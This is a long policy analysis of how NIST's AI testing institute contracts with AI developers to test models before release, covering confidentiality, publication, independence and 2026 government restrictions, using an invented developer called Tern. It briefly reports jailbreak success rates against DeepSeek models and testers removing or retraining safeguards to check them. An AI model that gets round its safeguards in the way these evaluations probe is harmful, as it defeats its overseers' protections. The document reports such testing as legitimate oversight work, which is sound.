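An amendment could deal with both problems. It would state that the scores are not proprietary, list the figures that NIST will publish, including the headline results of Tern's own tests, and set a publication date. It would also allow either side to publish the rest of the scores if the other published some early. Tern would give up some control over bad news but gain protection against a government leak of a single unflattering number.

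The model's answers need separate terms. Tern might claim them as its own data. ARIA's solution is to declare them non-proprietary, but that would not suit an unreleased model, whose answers may include an explanation of something dangerous. It would be better to keep the answers confidential and exempt only the scores and a general description from confidentiality.

Tern also has a reason to settle this in advance. The non-disclosure agreement protects only what the company marks as confidential, and the model's answers to thousands of questions sent over the internet won't each carry a notice unless somebody arranges it. One sentence in the agreement could cover all the answers.

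The parties cannot get a CRADA's protection against FOIA requests by amending the memorandum. If they want that protection for the scores, they need to do the research under section 3710a.

### Testers may need to change the model

NIST's consortium terms forbid altering the material that a member contributes. They also override click-through licences, the terms that people accept when they install a program or log in to a service. The 2018 form has neither clause.

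The ban on alteration makes sense for a vendor that lends a security product to a shared project and doesn't want its partners to take it apart. But AI testers often have good reasons to change a model. They may train it further to see whether its safeguards survive, or compress it to run on the computers in a classified facility. Asking the model questions surely doesn't alter it, and connecting it to other software probably doesn't either. Further training, however, changes the model's weights, which would be hard to argue is not an alteration.

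A developer can avoid the problem by making the change itself, as Tern does when it supplies the version with weaker safeguards. The institute then depends on Tern to remove the safeguards properly. If Tern left one in place by mistake, the institute would underestimate what the model could do without it.

The non-disclosure agreement has a similar but less obvious limit. It allows experiments, but NIST may make copies only as necessary for the employees who are entitled to review the information. If Tern handed over the weights, NIST might want to run ten copies at once to finish in time, or keep the original alongside a retrained version. A sensible reading of the agreement would allow this, but the parties shouldn't have to rely on interpretation when the weights are worth billions of dollars.

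The amendment should list the changes the institute may make, such as further training, compression and adding tools. It should allow as many copies as the tests need and require the institute to delete the altered ones afterwards. Tern might reasonably insist that its engineers watch any further training, or that the work take place on Tern's computers.

The clause on click-through licences helps the testers. A developer's ordinary terms of use may forbid users from trying to get past its safeguards, which the institute has to do. Without an override, a scientist who logged in to Tern's service might appear to accept that ban. The 2018 form replaces only prior agreements, so it doesn't clearly cover terms accepted a month after both sides sign. A scientist probably can't bind a federal agency with a click, but a cautious scientist might stop work to ask a lawyer.

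Adding one sentence to Appendix B would be enough: *This agreement prevails over any terms of use that a member of the project team accepts in order to gain access to the model, whenever that person accepts them.* A consortium member doesn't need this sentence, but it still needs permission to alter the model, because the consortium agreement itself bans alteration and overriding a licence doesn't lift that ban.

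### The model has to stay the same, and stay available

None of the three sets of terms requires Tern to leave the model unchanged during the test. If Tern improves the safeguards in the second week, the 54 failures will come from two versions of the model. ARIA has a technical rule against this. NIST requires that a chatbot can return to a starting state that stays fixed for the whole project, and that it not adapt from one user's session to the next. The company's employees may not help write the answers. The institute could copy these rules almost word for word.

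When the project ends, the 2018 form requires NIST to return or destroy any material the company provided, unless the parties agree otherwise in writing. If the weights count as material, NIST loses them. If someone then challenged the 9% figure in September, NIST staff could recheck their arithmetic but could not rerun the test.

Under ARIA, NIST must delete the company's software and passwords within 60 days but may keep one secure copy to show that it followed the rules. A developer is unlikely to let the government keep a copy of its best model. The developer could instead promise to preserve the tested version for a year and give the institute access if a dispute arises.

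Tern might also withdraw after seeing a bad score. Either side can end a CRADA with 30 days' notice, and can end the memorandum's non-disclosure agreement immediately. The CRADA's rules on data still apply after it ends, so NIST could still use the results. The ARIA agreement more explicitly lets NIST keep using the answers it collected before the company left. A memorandum should include a similar sentence, because the non-disclosure agreement doesn't cover results.

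### Who counts as NIST?

Under the 2018 form, the institute would need Tern's written consent to let an Army chemist read Tern's documents. NIST's actual agreements with developers, though, allow for evaluators from other agencies.

A recent request complicates this further. Officials at the institute "recently were asked to informally report to an office of the White House", according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The consent rule wouldn't stop an official from telling that office that Tern's model had failed a test, since that is a NIST result. But explaining how Tern's safeguards worked would share the company's secrets with what is arguably another "entity", and an official could easily do that by accident in an informal conversation.

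Tern and NIST could list which agencies and offices may receive information and what each may see. Specialists who run the tests might get everything they need, while other officials would get only the scores and a summary. The same list should go into the non-disclosure agreement, which covers only the NIST employees it names.

Even if Tern consents to an outside contractor's involvement, a contractor that hasn't signed anything with Tern owes it no contractual duty, so Tern may want a separate agreement with each one. NIST offers companies better terms on contractors in the ARIA agreement than in the food group's sample, because under ARIA NIST remains responsible for any obligations it delegates.

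For Tern's test, the amendment could name the contractors, require each to sign a standard confidentiality agreement with Tern before starting work, and adopt ARIA's rule on responsibility. It should also require the contractors to give up any patent rights that would conflict with the rest of the agreement, because otherwise one of them could own part of the new filter.

Tern would also have to list its own team in full, at least in a consortium. NIST requires members of the AI consortium to name everyone who contributes, even informally, and new people can't take part until NIST returns a signed amendment. If Tern needed an extra engineer in the last week of the test, getting the amendment signed might take longer than the engineer's work. A two-party agreement could let the lead scientists on each side approve new people by email.

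The institute might also want to measure uplift by comparing novice volunteers with and without the model. Under the 2018 form, research on people cannot begin until an ethics review or formal exemption is complete and NIST has approved it. With three months before Tern's release, the institute would benefit from having a standard design approved in advance and using it for several models.

### Warning others about the weakness

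Describing the weakness in Tern's safeguards may reveal Tern's proprietary information, especially if the institute's staff found the weakness by reading the confidential documents. They would be in a stronger position if they had found it through testing alone and kept dated notes to prove it, because information that NIST develops independently does not count as Tern's proprietary information.

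If other developers use similar safeguards, the institute could apparently warn them privately without waiting, because the 30-day review in the 2018 form applies to *public* disclosure. It could tell them what type of question to check, but not how Tern's safeguards work. The non-disclosure agreement is stricter. It lets NIST use Tern's information only for internal experiments or evaluation, so the institute could warn a competitor only if it left out everything it had learned from Tern.

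The best amendment would combine the exception for safety warnings in the Public Health Service's model CRADA with a timetable. For example, the institute would tell Tern at once, tell other affected developers after seven days, and warn the public once Tern had fixed the problem or after 60 days, whichever came first. The warning would omit details that would help someone exploit the weakness. Agreeing on the deadlines before anyone knows whose model has the problem matters more than their exact length.

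### Sharing the filter

The three sets of terms differ most on the joint filter. Under the consortium terms, every developer could use it for free. Under the memorandum, ordinary patent law would make Tern and the government co-owners of any patent, and NIST could license its share to Tern's competitors.

Under the 2018 form, anyone else who wants to license NIST's share of a joint invention could wait a long time. Suppose the two teams report the invention on June 10, 2027. Tern has until December 10 to file for a patent before NIST may do so. If Tern announces only in December that it intends to file, its option and the licence talks can last until December 2028. Until then, NIST can't license its share to anyone else, and it may end up giving Tern an exclusive licence.

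Relying on the rules on data to publish the filter's code would not avoid the 30-day review or the limits on passing on invention reports. NIST would receive a copy of the code, but publishing it would also disclose the invention.

Tern could agree to decline the licence option for safeguards, as consortium members do for all inventions. If Tern wanted to keep the option, the parties could limit the licence to Tern's own products, so that NIST could license the same filter to other developers. They could also shorten Tern's six-month option period to 30 days. In either case, Tern would keep its older inventions and the rest of its safety system.

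If Tern builds the filter into a new version of its main model, the new weights could count as CRADA data too. The amendment should exclude them from the exchange and give the institute access to the new version for testing.

### Publishing the report in time

For the report to appear on June 30, when Tern releases the model, the institute has to send Tern the complete draft by May 31. The joint filter won't exist until June 10, so that draft can't describe it. The institute would have to either publish the weakness without the fix, which is unfair to Tern, or delay the report until after the release, which is worse for Tern's first customers.

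A ten-day review would solve this. The institute could send the draft on June 18, after testing the filter, and still publish on June 30. Tern could review the draft faster if it marked the sensitive passages in its documents when handing them over. The memorandum gives Tern no right to a review, but Tern should probably ask for one, because a scientist at the institute might not recognise every trade secret in a 40-page report.

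The consortium's slower timetable suits a report on a whole industry. An agreement to test one model should also leave out the food group's five-year secrecy promise, or limit it to technical details, so that Tern can't use it to block the release of its score.

All these changes are easier to make before signing. Under the 2018 form, any later amendment needs the signatures of authorised representatives on both sides, and NIST alone has three signatories. Tern may release another model before the autumn, so the research plan should allow the two lead scientists to add new models themselves, on the same terms. Otherwise, the parties would have to negotiate an amendment for each new model as its release approached.

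## Do the agreements keep the institute independent of the companies it tests?

The agreements keep the institute only partly independent. NIST's standard terms don't let a company dictate what the testers conclude, but the institute needs each company's goodwill to get that company's next model. The institute has published very little about individual American models. Companies may be responsible for some of this, but since June 2026 much of it appears to have been the White House's decision.

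### Purpose, money and staff

Congress wrote section 3710a to help companies use government research, and under the U.S. Code that purpose is still meant to guide agencies when they let a laboratory sign CRADAs. The institute's priorities are similar. In March 2026 NIST listed five: spreading AI through the US economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

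An institute with those priorities can still test honestly, because a company gains from learning about a dangerous flaw before its customers do. The company gains much less when the flaw becomes public, so any pressure is more likely to affect what the institute publishes than what it finds.

Money is the most obvious way for a company to put pressure on the institute, because a CRADA allows a collaborator to pay the laboratory. The institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. A frontier developer could easily afford to double that. NIST's announcements of its agreements with developers mention no payments, so this is a legal possibility rather than a known problem. A sentence in the agreements banning payments would remove the risk, and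 NIST already bans them in its research collaboration agreements.

Congress also lets a laboratory accept a company's staff. NIST tells companies in its FAQ that their researchers may work at NIST, and that NIST researchers may work at a company that accepts them. Under the 2018 form, the company's staff can't join NIST's side of the project team, so a developer's engineer could work alongside NIST's testers but not as one of them.

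The company's right to accept or refuse visitors is more worrying, because the company might turn away a tester who judged its last model harshly. An older form from NIST (2009) barred either side from unreasonably withholding its acceptance. An agreement to test models on a company's premises should include the same words.

### Leaving on 30 days' notice

Either side can end a standard CRADA on 30 days' notice, so Tern, the invented developer, could give notice as soon as it learned its score. NIST could still publish the result, but Tern could decline to submit its next model, and the institute would have no contractual remedy.

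The institute has announced testing agreements with only five frontier developers, so losing one would leave a large gap in what it knows. The developer would lose less, since it could hire private testers or work with the British institute instead.

A company can influence a report without making a threat. A manager at the institute who hopes to receive a model from the company in August may cut the harshest paragraph of a report in June to avoid a quarrel. That decision would probably leave no written record, so outsiders could not tell it apart from ordinary editing.

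Congress did not require the exit clause. NIST and a developer could instead agree that the developer will submit every major model for two years, or that neither side can leave between the start of a test and the report. NIST would want to keep some rights to leave. For example, the template agreement from its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, lets NIST withdraw immediately if a foreign company or government takes control of the collaborator.

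The government also has leverage outside these agreements. In 2026 the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models over concerns about their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The department lifted the controls about two weeks later, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*. Anthropic said at the time that the institute's researchers had tested both its earlier and newer safeguards.

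A company that has seen the department restrict a competitor's models has good reason to keep cooperating with the department's testers, whatever its contract allows. This weakens the argument that companies hold all the power, but it also creates a risk that officials will use access to the institute, or a favourable result, to bargain with companies.

### Royalties for government inventors

A government scientist can earn money from an invention that a company licenses. Under the U.S. Code's *Distribution of royalties received by Federal agencies* (2024), the inventors receive the first $2,000 of the royalties each year and at least 15% of the rest. An inventor can receive at most $150,000 a year unless the President approves a larger award. The payments continue after the inventor leaves the government.

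If a licence earns $100,000 in a year and the invention has one inventor, the inventor receives at least $16,700, which is $2,000 plus 15% of the remaining $98,000. Agencies can pay more. NIH pays 25% on royalties above $50,000, so its inventor would receive $21,700.

Most of the remaining money goes to the laboratory where the invention occurred, which can spend it on research, training or rewards for other staff. A successful licence could therefore benefit the institute as a whole as well as the inventor.

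This would matter in an AI test if a NIST scientist helped invent a safeguard, a developer licensed it, and the scientist then tested that developer's next model. A finding that the safeguard had failed could reduce the scientist's income. Congress also lets laboratories allow current and former employees to help commercialise their inventions, within the agency's rules of conduct, so the scientist might be working with the developer on the product.

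The sums are likely to be small, though. NIST earned $66,596 from all its licences in fiscal 2024. If one person's invention had earned all of it, the minimum payment to that person would have been about $11,700. An invention would have to bring in about $989,000 a year for its inventor to reach the $150,000 cap at the minimum rate. Most tests will produce no patent, and a scientist who finds a serious flaw may gain more from the recognition than from any royalty.

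The royalty rules also apply to federal inventions licensed under other laws, so calling an agreement a memorandum doesn't remove this financial interest. A simple solution is to bar anyone who receives royalties from a developer from testing its models. If the developer declines its licence option, as consortium members do, there may be no royalties.

### What the conflict-of-interest rules cover

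The statute's rule on conflicts of interest is weaker than it sounds. Congress left agencies to set the standards, and the statute's examples all involve people who negotiate licences or agreements. None involves a laboratory that depends on a company for future access.

NIST's condition for its CRADAs is broader, because it covers the agency's own conflicts of interest as well as those of individual scientists. An official could reasonably ask whether NIST has a conflict when it judges a company whose next model it badly wants to see. But ethics officers normally look for financial interests, and NIST itself decides whether a proposed agreement meets the condition.

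The 2009 form also incorporated the federal ethics standards that prohibit private business interests incompatible with those of the Commerce Department. These would apply to a tester who owned shares in the developer, but not to one who had no financial stake and was afraid of losing access.

Berkeley Lab's *Requirements and Policies Manual* is more specific about whose interests matter. Its policy covers everyone with a substantial role in negotiating, approving or carrying out a CRADA, including division directors and licensing managers as well as lead scientists. NIST should do the same for AI tests, because managers have to keep developers cooperating and can soften a report even if they didn't run any of the tests.

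The ban on endorsements protects the institute's independence more than these rules do. If a developer can't advertise that NIST tested its model, it has less to gain from a flattering result. It also helps that the company has no formal veto over papers, although the institute may still delete a passage to avoid an argument about trade secrets. Both terms help only if the institute decides to publish.

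### What the institute gets from cooperation

Defenders of the agreements can fairly say that the institute would not get early access to models without the companies' cooperation. Developers keep unreleased models on their own servers, and the institute has no power of its own to demand access.

Government testers can do less without a developer's cooperation, as a test of a Chinese model shows. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. A week later, before the planned release of the model's weights, the American and British institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they had to estimate its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. They tested American models on more tasks and with the safeguards in the surrounding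 system switched off, and switching those off normally requires the developer's help.

Without the agreements, the institute would know less about American models. But the public benefits from that knowledge only if the institute publishes it, or if the developer or another agency acts on it. The possibility that problems might be fixed privately is a good argument for having the agreements, but a weaker argument that they keep the institute independent, since outsiders have to trust that the fixes were made.

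### The publication record

NIST had counted more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026. In its list of the institute's announcements through that spring, only two reports appear to be devoted to an American company's model. Both describe tests that the American and British institutes ran together in 2024, before the models were released.

NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) contains no results from the 2025 security work with the two companies. It refers readers to the companies' blogs, so the companies decided how to describe their own weaknesses.

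| Published | Subject | What the institute released |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Report with the British institute |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Report with the British institute |
| September 25, 2025 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems | Short notice referring readers to company blogs |
| September 30, 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | Evaluation with figures |
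| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Evaluation |
| July 17, 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Assessment with figures |
| July 23, 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Preliminary assessment with the British institute |

Two reports out of more than 40 evaluations is less than 5%. The share for American models may be higher, because the total could include Chinese models or several tests of one model. But even if only 20 of the evaluations were of American models, the institute would have published reports on only one in ten of them.

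The reports on Chinese models are much more direct. In September 2025 NIST announced that when testers used a common *jailbreak* (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

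The institute can publish quickly. It finished testing GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, and released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) nine days later. An American collaborator with a standard CRADA would still have had three weeks left to review the draft. The assessment's findings were mixed. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did, but seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese models with public weights.

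This contrast alone doesn't show that American companies have captured the institute. Anyone can download a model with public weights and test it without accepting the developer's terms. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also told the institute to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate. Testing an American model with public weights would be a better check of the institute's independence, because it wouldn't need an agreement for that either.

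The Kimi K3 assessment also contains the uncomfortable finding that some American models are good at hacking. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, the most capable models achieved the most serious kind of attack 20 times on average, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated company network, the most capable American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in an attack, against 17 for Kimi K3. NIST gave these results as averages and did not name the models in the text, so readers could not tell how one developer compared with another.

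### The June 2026 restriction

On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models. The Journal's unnamed sources said the pause would last while the government carried out the President's June 2 order on advanced AI. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials. The institute was to continue testing models and sharing its findings within the government.

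The Journal linked the decision to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern is a plausible reason to withhold technical details but a poor one to withhold every score, and it doesn't explain why the government couldn't publish a summary.

*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described the instruction as an order to stop, not pause. It also relied on another outlet's reporting, so it adds little independent confirmation. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the restriction, telling the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda.

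Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the President's science adviser in a June 26 letter to let the institute publish "to the extent possible". Budd also noted that under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share certain classified assessments of AI models with developers and researchers. So a developer might not see all of the government's findings about its own model.

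Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the Secretary of Commerce on August 13 to ask why the institute had reportedly removed documents about its testing agreements, and why it no longer published findings about propaganda in Chinese models. The key findings on GLM-5.2 are consistent with the second complaint, since they cover only capabilities, safeguards and security.

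The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments both came out in July, so the restriction was not a complete ban. In November, the Associated Press reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research. Both accounts could be accurate if publication ended after the summer. On November 24, the newest item under "News and Updates" on the institute's NIST page was still the GLM-5.2 assessment.

The companies don't seem to have asked for the restriction. OpenAI had called for a stronger institute a week before the Journal's story, which makes it less likely that OpenAI was behind the order. That support doesn't prove the institute was independent, because a company may support a tester that it expects to treat it gently.

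### Changes of director

The institute lost two leaders in 2026. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, was out after four days in April. According to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, officials pushed Burns out over ties to Anthropic, but The Daily Signal reported that the Commerce Department selected Chris Fall while Burns was still being hired.

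A recent employee of a company that the institute tests has a potential conflict of interest. The usual remedy is recusal, so that someone else decides matters involving the former employer. Recusal would have been awkward for the head of a small institute, but Anthropic was only one of the developers the institute worked with. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic at the time over the military's use of its models, so outsiders can't easily tell whether officials were protecting the institute from Anthropic's influence or punishing the company.

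When Fall resigned on July 20, a Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but on November 8 the acting head was still Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director only on June 30.

An acting head who also runs the rest of NIST has less time to argue with the White House about a report. The informal reporting to a White House office, which began that autumn, makes such arguments harder. Some critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the President could bring the institute more money and influence. Both could happen, because an institute can gain influence within the government while telling the public less.

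### Who is responsible for the silence

Under the standard CRADA, a company can keep its secrets out of a paper and delay publication for 30 days, but it can't require NIST to withhold NIST's own scores. The memoranda with developers may give companies more control, because they provide for sharing results confidentially.

The government chose the June restriction and could end it without changing any agreement. *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton has already become temporary head of the office of the national cyber director. The White House also chose not to publish the testing framework it completed in August, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

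The institute's last report devoted to an American model came out in December 2024, about 18 months before the June restriction, so the restriction can't explain why none appeared in between. The developers may have refused permission, or the institute may have stopped asking. The new administration may also have preferred to publicise the faults of Chinese models. The public record is consistent with all three explanations.

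A FOIA request could help show why a score was kept secret, because an agency must name the exemption it relies on. If NIST withheld the score as confidential business information, that would suggest the secrecy was for the company's benefit, whereas classification would be the government's choice. NIST could not refuse the request solely because it had been ordered not to publish, since such an order isn't an exemption.

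Without waiting for a request, NIST could also publish how many American models it had tested before release and how many reports it had withheld because a company asked or the government told it to. Those totals would not reveal any company's secrets.

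## Is a voluntary research agreement the right form for testing before release?

A CRADA is a good basis for developing tests with a willing company but a poor one for a test that can delay the company's product, because the standard terms are written for parties that can refuse or leave without penalty. In 2026 it became doubtful that AI developers could do so. The Trump administration calls its testing programme voluntary, but in June it forced one developer to withdraw two models and got another to postpone a full launch.

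### How the setting changed in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. An unsigned draft had set 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may have to wait longer.

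NIST has only a supporting role. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency lead the work and consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director.

Trump also said that the order's section on testing does not authorise a mandatory licence. But another section preserves agencies' existing powers, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them, applying export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on June 12. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw the models from everyone until July 1, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign.

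Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it apparently followed a jailbreak report from Amazon rather than a formal test against an agreed threshold. If so, almost two years of cooperation with the institute's testers did not protect Anthropic.

On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI and the government knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

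The White House finished its testing framework at the start of August. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that an official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. A month later, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the institute because it has tested American models jointly with its British counterpart.

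The framework doesn't cover models with public weights, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A developer can't recall these models after release, so testing them early would be especially useful.

News emerged on October 12 of a plan to move three senior officials from the institute, by then called CAISSI, to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. The Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the institute about six months earlier, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

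Under NIST's 2018 CRADA form, an official who joined the White House staff would presumably need the company's written consent to keep using its secrets. An official who stayed on NIST's payroll might not need consent, even though they now reported to people who influence when the company can release its model.

### Which terms still fit

A developer can still legally refuse to sign. Even so, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days when they plan releases. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that companies can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. A company can withhold early access, but the NSA can presumably test the model once it is on sale, so refusing mainly delays the government's test. It may also delay the release.

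This gives the government more bargaining power, because a developer that fears a delay is in a weak position to demand the usual 30-day review of a paper. The government could use that power to get something for the public, such as a promise to publish scores. It could also ask for favours unrelated to safety, and because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell which it has done.

NIST's standard notice period for leaving an agreement happens to be as long as the order's access period. Suppose Tern, the invented developer, gives the government access on May 31, 2027, and plans to release its model to trusted partners on June 30. If Tern gives notice on the first day, the agreement lasts until June 30, long enough to finish the test, so the notice period protects a test that has already begun. But being able to leave on notice protects Tern less than it used to, because leaving could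 put its next release at risk.

If a test ended on June 30, the usual publication review would delay the report until July 30, unless Tern agreed to a faster review. By then, trusted partners would have been using the model for a month.

Under a CRADA both sides normally get the data, but under the executive order agencies share their classified assessments with developers "as appropriate". Most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, as a critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* pointed out, so the engineers who could fix a weakness might not be allowed to read about it. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified benchmark with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting AI by risk are public. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court, whereas a CRADA at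 least gives them a contract.

Protection of secrets is the part of a CRADA that best fits testing before release. The order calls for protection of confidential information and intellectual property, and section 3710a already bans a laboratory from disclosing a collaborator's secrets. But a contract with NIST doesn't bind the NSA or the Treasury unless they sign it too. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract hackers, and a legal duty of secrecy would not stop them.

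Keeping the *results* secret is harder to justify. The five-year protection covers only research, and a test used to decide when a company may release a model looks less like research. This reason for withholding a score weakens as the score becomes more important, although the government might still be able to classify the score.

### Four ways to arrange the tests

The table compares a CRADA with three alternatives. The third row is based on Mingyan Liu's plan, published in October as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The fourth is based on the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress that would require outside assessment of the largest developers.

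| Form | Access | Secrecy | Publication | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRADA on NIST's 2018 form | By consent, for a named piece of research | Company's secrets permanently; results for up to five years | Either side may publish after 30 days; no duty to | 30 days' notice |
| Testing agreement without joint research | By consent | Ordinary FOIA exemptions and the Trade Secrets Act | As agreed | As agreed |
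| Federally funded research centre | By consent, under the President's order | Classified benchmark | Criteria for trusted partners public; scores probably not | Developer can stop taking part |
| Statutory duty (FRONTIER Act) | Required by law | Trade secrets and safeguards redacted; FOIA does not apply to reports given to the government | Developer publishes a redacted report within 30 days | None while the law covers the developer |

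### The case for staying voluntary

Scale AI, which works with the institute under what it calls a CRADA, makes the most detailed case for building on existing agreements. *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes that the government decide which risks to examine, outside evaluators build and run the tests, and developers formalise early access. Scale says this could start immediately, with no new law or agency. The company sells evaluations, so it would profit from the plan. Its division of work is still sensible, because a CRADA is better suited to building a test than to deciding whether to release a model.

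An agreement that covers only testing would also avoid the CRADA's patent terms. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued in May that developers could keep sharing models with the federal institute for a few weeks before release. It warned that a compulsory checkpoint would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. The White House similarly defended its own order as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry".

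The events of June weaken this argument. The government obtained much of the power that the think tank feared, but it did so without a compulsory law and therefore without the deadlines or appeals that a law would provide. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as a de facto system of involuntary preapproval. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress' article, reached much the same conclusion from the other side of politics.

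An article in the online journal Just Security argues that the courts would quickly stop a permit system that had no basis in statute. That is probably true of a formal system. But a court needs a decision to review, and when a company agrees to an informal request, as OpenAI did, there may be nothing to challenge.

The Congressional Research Service notes that when testing is voluntary, major developers may decline to take part, the government may define covered models too narrowly, or the review may be too short to find the risks. It adds that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency.

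### Assessment by federally funded research centres

Federally funded research and development centres do long-term work for a government sponsor and are usually run by a university or nonprofit. Liu names four that could assess AI models, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by MITRE. The Department of Defense would designate the assessors, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The arrangement is based on FedRAMP, the programme through which outside assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies use them.

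Liu's main objection to the present system is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. An outside assessor could catch mistakes. The centres' agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money and wouldn't lose a customer by writing a harsh report. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

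The plan would do more to make testing independent of companies than of the government. A centre that depends on the Department of Defense might hesitate to contradict it about a model the military wanted to buy. The plan also leaves access voluntary, so a centre would have no more power than NIST to get access if a developer refused.

A developer would have to trust another organisation with its secrets, and would want a direct agreement with the centre, as it would with any outside contractor. Liu wants NIST to consult the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency, then publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. This would be an improvement, because early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable and the government currently helps to choose who gets it under unpublished rules. However, the public would not learn from the criteria how a model had performed.

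### A legal duty to be tested

Supporters of a legal duty include some of the companies it would cover. In June OpenAI proposed that the institute be required to test frontier models before release. The institute could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the institute missed a deadline. Anthropic proposed a system like aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the President's order contains the basic structure of a workable system but should have been mandatory.

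A legal duty to submit models for testing before release would settle whether the government gets access, and it would treat competitors alike. A company could not avoid a test by leaving an agreement, and the testers would have less reason to soften a report to get access to the company's next model. Congress could also give developers a published standard, a deadline and a right to appeal, which the order does not give them.

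One serious practical objection, which Khan (2026) raises in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, is that there is no agreed way to measure some of the risks OpenAI wants the institute to test for, such as loss of control of a model. Another is that, under OpenAI's plan, the test would matter only if the institute had enough staff to finish on time, and with its present small budget it could easily fail to do so for an important model.

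A power to block releases also raises a constitutional problem. If a court treated a model or its output as protected speech, the government would probably have to set clear standards, decide quickly and give developers prompt access to a judge. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure and judicial review. That would be better for developers than the treatment Anthropic received in June, even though it would give the government an explicit power over them.

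### What the bills say about secrecy and publication

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It would apply its strictest rules to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess how well it manages catastrophic risks and to report at least every six months.

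The assessor would examine the company's whole system for managing risk and might not look at a particular model until it was on sale, so the assessment is not quite a test before release. The developer would have to publish the results of its own risk assessments by the time it released a new model. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time, and the Secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

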